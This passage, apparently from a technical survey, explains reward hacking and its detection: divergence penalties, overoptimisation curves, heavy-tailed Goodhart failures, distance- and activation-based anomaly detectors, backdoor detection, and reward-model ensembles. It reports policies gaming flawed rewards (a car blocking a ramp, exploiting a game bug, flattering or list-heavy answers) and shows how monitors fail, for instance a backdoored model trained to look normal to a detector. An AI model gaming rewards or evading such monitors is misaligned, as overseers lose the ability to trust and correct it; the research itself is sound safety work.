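To estimate the divergence from samples, Laidlaw and colleagues train a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the new policy's states and actions from the base policy's. Its output approximates the logarithm of μ_new/μ_base. A few extreme outputs can dominate the estimate of χ², so the researchers leave out the top and bottom 1% of values before averaging. This keeps training stable, but a behaviour that made up 0.1% of the sample could drop out of the estimate entirely.

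*Robust Optimization* found that policies trained by the original method still visited states that the base policy never visited. It attributed this to training the discriminator too little, and more training greatly reduced the visits. It detected no such visits in the pandemic and glucose tasks, but warned that the discriminator may have missed rare ones.

### Small changes in action, large changes in outcome

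Developers usually measure how far a policy has moved from the base policy by comparing the two policies' choices in the same situation, then averaging over the situations that arise. This distance between action distributions is much easier to compute than a distance between occupancy measures, but it can stay small even when the two policies end up in completely different situations.

Suppose that at each step the base policy has a 1% chance of taking an exit it cannot return from, and the new policy has a 2% chance. The χ² divergence between their choices at any one step is only about 0.01, but after 50 steps, 39% of the base policy's runs have taken the exit, compared with 64% of the new policy's.

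Laidlaw and colleagues use an exit like this to prove that penalties on action distance cannot guarantee an improvement in the true reward. In their construction, the new policy doubles a small chance of leaving. With a long enough horizon, this chance can be arbitrarily small, so the penalty approaches zero, but the share of time spent beyond the exit still rises by about a third. If the proxy reward is higher beyond the exit but the true reward is lower there, the new policy scores higher on the penalised proxy and lower on the true reward. The proof covers a wide family of distances and any way of scaling them.

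Something similar happens in their glucose task, where the policy decides how much insulin to give simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The true reward is a standard measure of risk to the patient's health, but the proxy prioritizes the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step looks much like the base policy, but its patients' glucose levels drift far outside the healthy range. In the pandemic task, the policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out the political damage some decisions cause.

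The researchers trained policies on each proxy with a χ² penalty for moving away from the base policy. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs.

| Training | Glucose (thousands) | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy, no penalty | −599.0 | −29.57 |
| Proxy, penalty on action distance | −74.8 | −12.29 |
| Proxy, penalty on occupancy distance | −47.6 | −11.17 |
| Base policy | −72.6 | −12.26 |
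| True reward | −43.4 | −2.65 |

In the glucose and pandemic tasks, penalising action distance prevented the worst of the hacking but left the policies no better than the base policy. With the occupancy penalty, the glucose policy achieved 86% of the improvement that came from training on the true reward, while the pandemic policy achieved only 11%. In the traffic task, the type of distance mattered less, and both penalties roughly halved the base policy's total commute time.

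The researchers used the true reward to pick the best strength for each penalty, so these results show what a penalty can do when its strength is well chosen. A designer without the true reward could easily pick a bad strength. In the traffic task, an occupancy penalty at a quarter of the best strength gave a true reward of about −54,000, almost as bad as no penalty.

The two distances are equal for a chatbot that answers a single prompt, because the answer doesn't affect which prompt comes next. If the distance is the KL divergence discussed below, they are still equal when the model produces its answer one piece at a time, since the text so far records every earlier choice. They are no longer equal once a model uses tools or holds long conversations, because it receives replies it doesn't control and its early choices affect what it encounters later.

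### Why the choice of divergence matters

The usual method of training language models on human judgements includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Liu and colleagues give its purpose as stabilising training when the reward model is noisy or misspecified. The penalty normally uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of

ln(μ_new / μ_base)

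The unit is the nat. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1, so it grows much faster when the new policy often produces outputs that used to be rare.

Suppose a model praises the user's question in 2% of its answers before training and 90% afterwards. If nothing else about the answers changes, the KL divergence is about 3.2 nats and χ² is about 39.5. If the original rate were a hundred times lower, at 0.02%, the KL divergence would rise to only 7.3 nats, while χ² would rise to about 4,050.

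A small χ² guarantees a small KL divergence, because the KL divergence is never more than ln(1 + χ²), but the reverse isn't true. At the minimum χ² of 11.1, a policy's KL divergence may be as high as 2.5 nats or very close to zero. The theorem therefore sets no useful minimum for KL divergence, which is the quantity developers of language models usually track.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared KL and χ² penalties on a 1.4-billion-parameter language model. The proxy was a 70-million-parameter reward model, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the true reward. The base policy scored 16.37 on the larger reward model. Training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16, while the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best χ² penalty to 16.94. The difference between the penalties was small, but the χ² results were more consistent. When another language model compared the answers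 with the base policy's, the five χ² policies won between 52% and 54% of the time. The five KL policies won between 12% and 54% of the time, because one had hacked the reward. One failure in five is weak evidence that χ² is more reliable, and in the pandemic task a KL version gave the best result of any occupancy penalty.

(They did not train a policy directly on the 8-billion-parameter model, because they found that it too could be hacked with enough optimisation.)

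### Rising and falling rewards

The idea of using a large reward model in place of people comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They had a "gold-standard" reward model label the data, trained proxy reward models on those labels, and then optimised policies against the proxies. The gold score rose at first and later fell, which they called overoptimisation. For reinforcement learning, the curve follows

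R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and α and β are constants that depend on the size of the proxy model and its training data.

The gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). It returns to its starting level when d is e times its value at the peak, where the KL divergence is 7.4 times as large. So if the score peaks at 10 nats, the policy is no better at 74 nats than it was at the start. But estimating α and β requires gold scores, so a developer who has only the proxy score and the KL divergence can't tell from them where the peak is.

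*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found a curve of the same shape for methods that train directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model, though a quadratic in d fitted about as well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the original study did not find an explicit law for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data.

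### Errors with heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a policy can fail badly even when its KL divergence stays small, though these curves might suggest otherwise. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Their result depends on how often the proxy reward is wrong by an enormous amount. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the bell curve, the probability of a value above t falls at least exponentially as t grows. In a heavy-tailed distribution it falls more slowly, so extreme values are still rare but much more common than under a bell curve.

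Suppose the errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed. For any high score t, we can change the base policy so that outputs scoring above t occur with probability c/t, where c is fixed. These outputs raise the average proxy reward by about c or more, because each scores more than t. The KL divergence from the base policy is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which their probability increased. With a heavy tail, this logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence falls towards zero as t rises, while the gain in proxy reward remains.

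Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is bell-shaped but heavy-tailed. The table shows their construction applied to this distribution with c = 10.

| Score t | Outputs above t, base policy | Outputs above t, new policy | Gain in average proxy reward | KL divergence (nats) | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 907,000 | 1 in 10 | 15 | 1.05 | 9,100 |
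| 1,000 | 1 in 907 million | 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.15 | 91,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 907 trillion | 1 in 10,000 | 15 | 0.0024 | 9.1 million |

A gain of 15 is nearly nine standard deviations, and a larger c can make the gain arbitrarily large without any improvement in the outputs. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward has light tails, its gain must shrink towards zero (or below) as the KL divergence shrinks towards zero.

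This distribution has a finite variance, so the theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues still applies, and χ² grows as the KL divergence shrinks. The policy in the last row has an enormous χ² and a tiny KL divergence, but it is still hard to catch because it behaves unusually in only one output in 10,000. An observer would need about 30,000 outputs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one unusual output, so the policy can have a clean test record.

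Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to see whether their rewards had heavy tails. The scores from one model on 16,000 ordinary model responses roughly followed a bell curve, as did the scores from the other on 30,000 random strings. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the best one 1% of the time would raise the average reward by less than 0.03, despite a KL divergence of about 13 nats. However, they could search only a tiny fraction of the possible strings, and other reward models may behave differently. A bounded reward, such as 1 when a program passes its tests and 0 when it fails, cannot have a heavy tail, though it can still be wrong.

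Light tails are not enough for safety, however. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and also independent of the true reward, relaxing the KL penalty makes the true reward rise without limit. Gao and colleagues observed the opposite, and Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that real errors depend on quality. Suppose a reward model makes no errors on very good or very bad answers but large random ones on mediocre answers. Its errors average zero at every level of quality, but nearly all of the very highest scores will go to mediocre answers.

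### Where to look for the errors

The proxy's accuracy on the outputs it scores highly is therefore what matters. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) reaches this conclusion mathematically. If a reward model is inaccurate in the high-reward region, the trained policy may look acceptable at a small KL divergence and then collapse as the divergence grows. Few ordinary outputs fall in that region, so sampling them is a poor way to find these errors.

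*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified model with one good output and K bad ones. The base model produces a bad output with total probability ε, and a language-model judge mistakenly prefers the bad outputs to the good one. The judge's average error on the base model's outputs is tiny because bad outputs are rare. Before training, experts label some outputs, and the developer corrects the judge's score for each labelled output.

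Suppose 100 bad outputs have a total probability of 0.1%, the experts label outputs from the base model, and training is strong enough to expose the judge's errors. The formulas of Dandapanthula and colleagues show that even after about 71,000 labels, there is at least a 95% chance that the trained model will produce bad outputs at least 11% of the time. With stronger optimisation, this share approaches 100%.

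The proposed alternative is envelope sampling. For each possible output, it finds the highest probability that any model trained on one of a range of plausible corrections to the judge could give it. Experts then label outputs sampled in proportion to these maximum probabilities. In the same example, about 1,500 labels are enough to find all 100 bad outputs with 95% confidence. The gain is so large partly because each label in this setup corrects only one output, whereas a real judge might generalise from a few examples.

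The method assumes that the true reward lies within a certain distance of the judge's, and Dandapanthula and colleagues admit that this usually can't be verified. Still, in two experiments, one on writing clinical notes and one on sycophancy, they found that the method reduced reward hacking, while correcting the judge with the base model's outputs did not.

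## Detecting reward hacking by distance from trusted behaviour

If a policy has to change its behaviour to exploit a flawed reward, an engineer might catch it by measuring how far its behaviour differs from that of a policy she already trusts. She wouldn't need to know the true reward. Pan and colleagues set out this approach in 2022, after experiments in which reward hacking appeared with little warning.

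### Sudden failures in larger networks

They used four simulated tasks: traffic, a pandemic, insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes, and Riverraid, an Atari game in which the player flies a plane over a river and shoots enemies. They trained networks of different sizes on each of the nine flawed rewards. The largest had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) as the smallest, depending on the task. Larger networks tended to earn more of the proxy reward and less of the true one.

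| Task | Flaw in the reward | Did the true reward fall? | Was there a sudden change as networks grew? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration penalised too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Lane changes penalised too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed monitored only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Illness penalised too little | No | No |
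| Pandemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Smooth movement given too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Glucose | Health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

In four of the five harmful cases, the true reward dropped sharply at a certain size, because larger networks had found a different strategy. Pan and colleagues call these changes phase transitions. The car that stops on the ramp is one of them. In the pandemic task, larger networks tightened restrictions early, before hospitals filled up. This kept both illness and the average level of restrictions low, but it meant strict rules at a time when the public could see no emergency, and the true reward counted the political cost. (A real government might well prefer the larger network's policy. It counts as a failure here because of the weight the true reward gives to politics.)

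Training length mattered as well as network size. In Riverraid, giving smooth movement too little weight did no harm as networks grew, but the true reward rose at first and then fell with longer training.

Anyone who had extrapolated from the smaller networks would have expected the larger ones to behave well. Checking the correlation between the two rewards would not have helped much either, since in most cases it stayed positive even for the trained policies. So Pan and colleagues looked for a way to detect the change from behaviour alone.

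### Comparing actions with a trusted policy

Their detection task, Polynomaly, covers five of the flawed rewards, four in traffic and one in the pandemic. For each reward, they trained policies of various sizes and chose a small or medium-sized one with acceptable results as the trusted policy. They left out policies that were neither clearly acceptable nor clearly problematic, which presumably made the task easier.

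A detector first runs the unknown policy 5 times for 270 steps each in the traffic simulation, or 32 times for 200 days each in the pandemic simulation. At every tenth step in traffic, and every day in the pandemic, it computes how likely the unknown policy and the trusted policy would each be to take each action in the situation the unknown policy has reached. It then measures the distance between the two sets of probabilities.

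Suppose that on some day of the pandemic the trusted policy would tighten restrictions with a probability of 10%, keep them with 80% and relax them with 10%. The unknown policy's probabilities are 70%, 20% and 10%. One of the measures that Pan and colleagues use is the Hellinger distance, which they define as

½ Σ (√p − √q)²

where p and q are the two policies' probabilities for an action. This comes to 0.24, on a scale from 0 to 1. Another is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the average of each policy's KL divergence from an equal mixture of the two. It comes to 0.22 nats, with a maximum of 0.69. Both measures stay finite even if one policy does something the other never does, unlike the chi-squared divergence.

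Finally, the detector combines these distances into one score, either their mean or their range (the largest minus the smallest), and flags the policy if the score exceeds a threshold. The table gives the AUROC of three such detectors.

| Task and flaw | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
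| Merging, wrong scope | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging, speed instead of commute time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Pandemic, political cost left out | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector falls below 60% on at least one task. The most surprising result is for the car on the ramp, in the third row. A person watching the simulation would see at once that the car was blocking the ramp, yet the two detectors that use the mean do little better than guessing. One likely reason is that they compare accelerations, and the score doesn't reflect whether the car ever arrives. The trusted network in this task also had only a single layer of four units, so a larger network that merged more skilfully may have differed from it about as much as one that blocked the ramp.

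In the pandemic task, the range of distances from the trusted policy detects reward hacking far better than the mean distance, perhaps because the policies disagree on only a few important days. Suppose a harmful policy differs from the trusted one by 0.9 on 5 days out of 200 and by 0.02 on the rest. Its mean distance is about 0.04 and its range is 0.88. A harmless policy that differs by 0.1 every day has a mean of 0.1 and a range of zero, so it looks more suspicious than the harmful policy by the mean but less suspicious by the range. In three of the traffic tasks, though, the range does worse than the mean.

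These percentages rest on very few policies. The first row has seven problematic policies and three acceptable ones, which make 21 pairs, so 81.0% means 17 pairs in the right order and 76.2% means 16. Random scores would reach 81% or more on this task about 9% of the time. Pan and colleagues also report the best F-1 score each detector achieves at any threshold. (F-1 is the harmonic mean of two shares: the share of flagged policies that are problematic, and the share of problematic policies that the detector flags.) In the first row all three detectors have a best F-1 of 0.824. Flagging all ten policies without looking at them gives

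2 × 0.7 × 1 / (0.7 + 1) = 0.824

as well, so by this measure the detectors were no use there.

Picking the best detector for each row would give an average AUROC of 80.8%, but it requires the labels. The best single detector, the range, averages 73.4%. An engineer with a new task and no labels wouldn't know which detector to use.

### Skill also creates distance

A policy can differ from the trusted policies by being better, because Pan and colleagues chose trusted policies with acceptable but not maximal reward. This is the main difficulty, and more policies and better distance measures would not remove it. The theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues implies that any large gain in the proxy reward requires a large shift in behaviour, whether or not the true reward improves.

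In Riverraid, a single reward led to both better play and cheating. This reward included a penalty for shooting and favoured planes that stayed alive and rarely fired. Larger networks usually flew better, survived much longer and scored more points, which was the true reward. But some networks stayed alive by exploiting a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game went on. Both strategies differ from the play of a small, clumsy network, so distance from that network would not show which one is the cheat.

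Wang and colleagues make the same criticism of the KL divergence that developers track when training language models. KL divergence adds up all the changes in word probabilities regardless of direction.

### Outliers inside a reward model

Two equally good answers to a question can share hardly any words. Some researchers therefore measure distance between activations, the numbers a network computes as it turns its input into an output.

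Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, built a reward model that compresses each answer into a list of numbers before scoring it. Training maximises

I(S; Y) − β I(X; S | Y)

Here X is the pair of answers that a person compared, S is the compressed version, Y is the person's preference, I is mutual information and β sets the strength of the penalty. The first term favours information that helps predict the preference, and the second penalises everything else. Ideally, the compressed version keeps information about whether an answer is helpful and discards information about its length.

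When a language model was trained on an ordinary reward model and its answers were passed through InfoRM, hacked answers mostly landed far from the answers the model had given before reinforcement learning. The Cluster Separation Index measures this separation. It groups the new answers into clusters, multiplies the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest old answer by the number of answers in the cluster, and adds up the results. If 90 answers form a cluster 0.5 units from the nearest old answer and 10 form another 8 units away, the index is 90 × 0.5 + 10 × 8, or 125. If all 100 were in the nearby cluster, it would be 50. In one training run, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700, when outliers appeared, and stayed high.

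A later version of the work, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replaces the clusters with the Mahalanobis distance:

D = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

where x is the new answer's list of numbers, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the old answers' lists. This distance takes account of which combinations of values are normal. Suppose two features each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the centre in the ordinary sense. But high values of the two features usually go together, so the first point has a Mahalanobis distance of 2.1 and the second has one of 8.9.

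If the old answers follow a multivariate bell curve, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, so one can calculate the probability of a value at least as large. Miao and colleagues flag an answer when this probability is below 1%, and track the share of answers flagged. Across four language models and fifteen datasets, they found that hacked answers consistently appeared as outliers. Ordinary distance and the angle between lists separated them less clearly.

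A flagged answer is not necessarily a hack, because an answer can also be unusual if it is better than the others. The method also depends on InfoRM's compression, according to both versions of the work. In an ordinary reward model, outliers were not a reliable sign of hacking.

GPT-4 decided which answers counted as hacked, using a list of known habits such as excessive caution, repetition and missing the point of the question. In the 2025 experiments, the reference answers came from models fine-tuned on ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. This further weakens the evidence, because GPT-4 could miss a fault common to OpenAI's models that the reference answers also contain.

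Miao and colleagues went on to penalise the Mahalanobis distance during training. The share of outliers stayed low, as expected, since the model was trained to keep it low. GPT-4's comparisons of the answers are better evidence. On prompts about harmful requests, one model trained with the penalty won 39% of comparisons against the version without it and lost 16%. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) uses the same measure, citing fewer outliers as a sign that its own training method overcomes hacking. This is reasonable only to the extent that the outliers are still the hacked answers under the new method.

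### Unusual routes to an ordinary answer

A model's answer can look fine even when the model reached it in an unusual way. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which Paul Christiano and Mark Xu described in 2022, aims to flag such cases without fully explaining them. In its simplest form, an engineer collects a model's activations on cases she trusts, fits a multivariate normal distribution to them, and scores each new case by the Mahalanobis distance of its activations from that distribution.

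Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested this method and many variants on models with a planted fault. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when a prompt contained an "Alice-like" name and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a "Bob-like" name. The trusted cases were easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, and the test cases were hard questions with other names from both groups. This setup imitates the position of a supervisor who can check easy answers but not hard ones.

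An earlier version of these datasets had only one name of each kind, so a detector could succeed by detecting that the prompt didn't contain "Alice". When more names were added, detection improved on one task and got worse or stayed the same on the others.

With plain Mahalanobis scoring, the average AUROC was 82% for Mistral and 74% for Llama, but results varied widely between tasks. On arithmetic, the detectors averaged between 86% and 97%. On the two other tasks where Llama learned the faulty rule, judging city populations and judging sentiment, they averaged 49% and 53%. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector worked across all the models and tasks. Combining detectors was unlikely to help much, because most of the activation-based ones succeeded and failed on the same data.

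One result supports the idea. For Mistral, Mahalanobis scoring identified Bob-like cases slightly better when the faulty rule gave the right answer (83%) than when it gave a different one (79%). Checking answers could not have found the cases where the answer was right. But a detector that picks up an unusual process will also flag runs in which nothing went wrong.

Johnston and colleagues compare their work with Roger and colleagues' 2023 benchmarks for detecting measurement tampering, in which a measurement shows a good outcome that didn't happen. Each generated story in the benchmarks comes with a fallible measurement and the true outcome. Developers get a trusted set in which the measurement is correct, and their classifier must find the false measurements in the remaining data. The engineer is in a similar position if a blocked ramp shows up as excellent traffic flow. She needs some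 runs in which she knows the good reading was deserved, and she has to hope that runs with undeserved good readings look different inside the network.

More recent work has much better results on planted faults. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) make a thousand or more small random changes to a network's parameters and record how each change affects the network's answers to the new case and to trusted cases. If two answers depend on the same internal processes, the same changes should disrupt both. A new case is suspicious if its disruptions correlate poorly with those of the trusted cases.

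They tested this on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off. Their language models gave a hostile reply when the trigger was present and answered normally otherwise.

| Trigger, in Gemma 2 2B | AUROC of Mahalanobis distance | AUROC of the new method |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag in the prompt | 94% | 100% |
| A biography suggesting that the user is a software engineer | 55% | 98% |
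| A fixed tag, with training that also penalised detectable activations | 66% | 100% |

The last row shows a risk of using a detector's score in training: the model kept the backdoor and learned to give it less unusual activations. The new method still found the backdoor, but it took about 12 seconds per case on this small model, compared with about 0.1 seconds for methods based on activations.

It is unclear how well this would work for reward hacking. Lyons Keenan and colleagues explain their success by arguing that a backdoor must leave ordinary answers unchanged, and so has to rely on parameters that those answers hardly use. Training on a flawed reward can spread a habit such as flattery through all of a model's answers, so the habit doesn't have to rely on separate parameters.

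### Twenty conversations in Swahili

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, measure what novelty detection adds to an ordinary safety classifier. They trained a classifier on safe and unsafe conversations, leaving out seven kinds of failure, then tested it on those seven. They set the threshold so that it flagged 1% of ordinary safe conversations. The classifier alone caught an average of 31.3% of these failures, and adding a Mahalanobis distance to its score raised this to 38.1%.

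| Kind of failure | Caught by the classifier alone | Caught with Mahalanobis distance added |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) | 46.3% | 64.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% |
| Attempts to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| Hidden use of tools | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% |

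With another family of models, the best combined detector built on a 1.5-billion-parameter model did at least as well as a classifier about 20 times larger. But the combined detector missed nearly all of the insecure code and the lies about tools. Feng and colleagues also tried perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under a language model, and found that a few odd words in a long conversation hardly changed the average. The mean distance in Polynomaly has the same weakness.

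To test how often novelty alone causes false alarms, the researchers translated harmless conversations into Swahili. The classifier flagged none of them, and the version with Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4%. After they added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the reference data and refitted the detector, false alarms fell to 7.6%. Its average detection rate across familiar and unfamiliar kinds of failure did not change.

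Refitting is a practical fix for Swahili, but it depends on somebody correctly judging that the 20 conversations are harmless, because the calculation is the same whether or not they are.

### When the reference contains the error

All these methods need a reference free of the error they are meant to find, whether it is a trusted policy, a set of old answers or a collection of activations. Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested the effect of a contaminated reference on an image classifier with a backdoor. With a clean reference, one version of their method had an AUROC of 99.7%. This fell to 87.8% when 5% of the reference images contained the backdoor's trigger, but the same share of images with a different trigger had no measurable effect. A reference can therefore contain other faults and still be useful.

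For Mahalanobis distance, a simple calculation shows why contamination matters. Suppose clean behaviour has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on some feature, and hacked behaviour has the same spread around a mean of d. If a fraction ε of the reference is hacked, its mean moves to εd and its variance grows to 1 + ε(1 − ε)d². A typical hacked case is then at a distance of

(1 − ε)d / √(1 + ε(1 − ε)d²)

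If d is 8 and the alarm threshold is 3, the hacked case is at a distance of 8 from a clean reference. The distance falls to 3.8 if 5% of the reference is hacked behaviour, to 2.8 at 10% and to 1.9 at 20%. Making the hack more extreme doesn't help much, because the distance can never exceed √((1 − ε)/ε), where ε is the hacked fraction, and this limit is exactly 3 at 10% contamination. If 90% of the reference is hacked behaviour, the hacked case is at 0.3 and a typical clean one is at 2.8. So if an engineer refitted her detector on months of data in which cars mostly blocked the ramp, it would score a car that merged as more unusual than one that blocked the ramp.

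Refitting can also hide a slow change. Suppose each round of training moves the average behaviour by one standard deviation, and the engineer then refits the reference on the latest version. Each comparison gives a distance of about 1, so the alarm never sounds, even though the behaviour has moved by 8 after eight rounds. A reference fixed at the start would have raised the alarm in the fourth round. But it would also raise more and more false alarms as users, languages and the system changed in harmless ways, so she can't keep it for ever. Before each refit, somebody has to judge the new runs by the intended objective, and any hack they mistake for good work becomes part of the reference.

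## Why uncertainty estimates for reward models miss shared errors

Another approach uses uncertainty in the reward model's scores as a warning, and needs no record of acceptable behaviour. Developers train reward models on a limited number of human judgements, so some scores must be less reliable than others. If each score came with a sound margin of error, training could keep the policy away from answers with high but doubtful scores, without anyone having to say in advance what a hacked answer looks like.

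*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating the uncertainty in reward models' scores, lists many attempts to reduce reward hacking by penalising or discarding answers whose scores are uncertain. The most common method is an ensemble, in which a developer trains several reward models on the same judgements, starting each from different random values. The models' scores should agree where the judgements determine what the score should be, and vary elsewhere.

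One technical point matters before anybody can measure the scatter. The usual training rule takes the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B to be

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where r is the score. Adding 100 to both scores changes nothing, so two equally good models could be 100 points apart on every answer. To make disagreement meaningful, the developer has to add a penalty that pulls the scores towards zero. *RewardUQ* calls this step crucial and says that people often overlook it.

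### When one model is wrong and when all of them are

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes three ways to combine the scores: take their mean, take the lowest, or take the mean and subtract a multiple λ of their variance. Suppose an off-topic answer deserves a score of about 0, and five models give it 0.2, 0.1, 4.0, 0.0 and 0.2. The mean is 0.9, so a policy can still gain from the third model's mistake. The other two rules prevent this in this example, since the lowest score is 0 and the mean minus half the variance is about −0.6.

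They work because only one model is wrong. Suppose instead that each model's score is

score = true reward + b + noise

where b is an error that all the models share and the noise is independent for each model, with a standard deviation of s. Let b be 1 and s be 0.2. For an answer with a true reward of 0, the five scores might be 1.1, 0.8, 1.3, 0.9 and 0.9. Their mean is 1.0 and their standard deviation is 0.2. The lowest score is 0.8, and subtracting half the variance gives 0.98. Someone who treated the scores as five independent measurements would be 95% confident that the true reward lay between 0.75 and 1.25.

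Disagreement among the models estimates s, the spread of their individual noise, but not b, the error they share. Calculating the standard deviation involves subtracting the mean from each score, which removes both the true reward and b, so the result would still be 0.2 if b were 0 or 50. Adding models doesn't help, because the mean of a hundred scores would still be within about 0.04 of the wrong value. If the noise follows a bell curve, only about one model in 3.5 million would score this answer at 0 or below, so even the lowest score will almost always be too high. Subtracting five standard deviations would bring this answer down to 0, but it would also reduce a correct score of 1 to 0.

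(A bias that raised every score equally would be harmless, because training compares answers with each other. The trouble starts when b is 1 for, say, answers with bullet points and 0 for the rest.)

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no analysis of the scores can detect an error that all the models share. Bullet points might really make an answer better by 1, or every model might overrate them by 1. The scores are the same in both cases, and so is anything computed from them, so the likelihood ratio is 1, as it was for the agent in the corridor.

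They also bound the damage when a system writes K candidate answers and keeps the one with the highest mean score. If the errors average zero across candidates and their tails are no heavier than a bell curve's, the winning score overstates the answer's quality, on average, by at most

√(2v ln K)

where v is the variance of the ensemble's mean error (for errors that follow a bell curve). Suppose b varies from answer to answer with a standard deviation of 1. With five models, noise of 0.2 and 32 candidates, v is 1 + 0.04/5 and the bound is 2.64. Without the shared error it would be 0.24. Using a hundred models instead of five lowers the 2.64 to 2.63.

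### Twenty-five models with nearly equal accuracy

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) investigated how much of the error in real reward models is shared. They pretrained a language model on general text five times, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each of the five on human judgements five times. This gave 25 reward models for each combination of task and model size, across three tasks and three sizes. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, replying helpfully to users, and summarising news articles without factual errors.

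The 25 reward models performed similarly on held-out data. The largest ones predicted people's choices between Reddit summaries with an average accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points across models. Their scores diverged when the researchers used them for best-of-n selection, in which a language model writes n answers and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. With 64 summaries to choose from, a reward model gave its own picks an average score of 2.88. Models with the same pretraining gave those picks 2.63, and models with different pretraining gave them 2.35. With only one summary, and therefore no selection, all three averages were the same.

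Part of the error differs between models, so an ensemble can remove some of it. The table shows how often the Reddit summary that the largest reward models chose from 64 candidates beat one from the original model.

| Reward models used | Rule for combining scores | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| One | None | 85.3% |
| Five, same pretraining, different fine-tuning | Mean | 87.3% |
| Five, different pretraining | Mean | 90.0% |
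| Five, different pretraining | Mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% |
| Five, different pretraining | Lowest score | 88.3% |

An even larger reward model picked the winners, but it was trained on the same human judgements, so it may share some of the errors. A separate language model that was not trained on those judgements also preferred the ensembles' choices.

The last two rows give little support to the idea of using uncertainty as a warning. Penalising disagreement did slightly worse than ignoring it, though it helped a little with the smallest models (73.1% against 72.1%). Most of the gain came from averaging, which needs no estimate of uncertainty.

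### The count that showed the shift

Reinforcement learning moved the policies much further from the original model than best-of-n selection did. Eisenstein and colleagues checked the results by hand and found five behaviors that the ensembles had failed to prevent, including several in summarization. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the posts. Policies trained to write factually accurate news summaries wrote shorter ones and left out numbers, presumably because a summary with few claims contains few mistakes.

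The clearest example is the helpful assistant, which began to answer in lists. About 8% of answers in the human preference data were lists, with roughly the same share among preferred and rejected answers. After training on the ensemble's mean score, about 50% of the assistant's answers were lists. Training separately on three of the ensemble's five members gave similar figures. The members all gave lists high scores, so the ensemble did not mark them as uncertain.

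The share of answers written as lists rose from 8% to 50%, which the researchers measured with a regular expression, a pattern that a computer can search for in text. Suppose an engineer checks 20 answers and raises an alarm if at least six are lists. She would get a false alarm about 0.4% of the time at the old rate and catch the change 98% of the time at the new one. The uncertainty estimate missed this effect of the wrong reward because it measured something else.

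She would have to think of counting lists. She could instead track a thousand features automatically, but at that false-alarm rate about four would set off an alarm by chance. A larger sample would fix that. Deciding which of the real changes are bad is harder, since a list is sometimes the best answer. But the preference data showed no sign that people wanted more lists, so a sixfold increase deserves an explanation.

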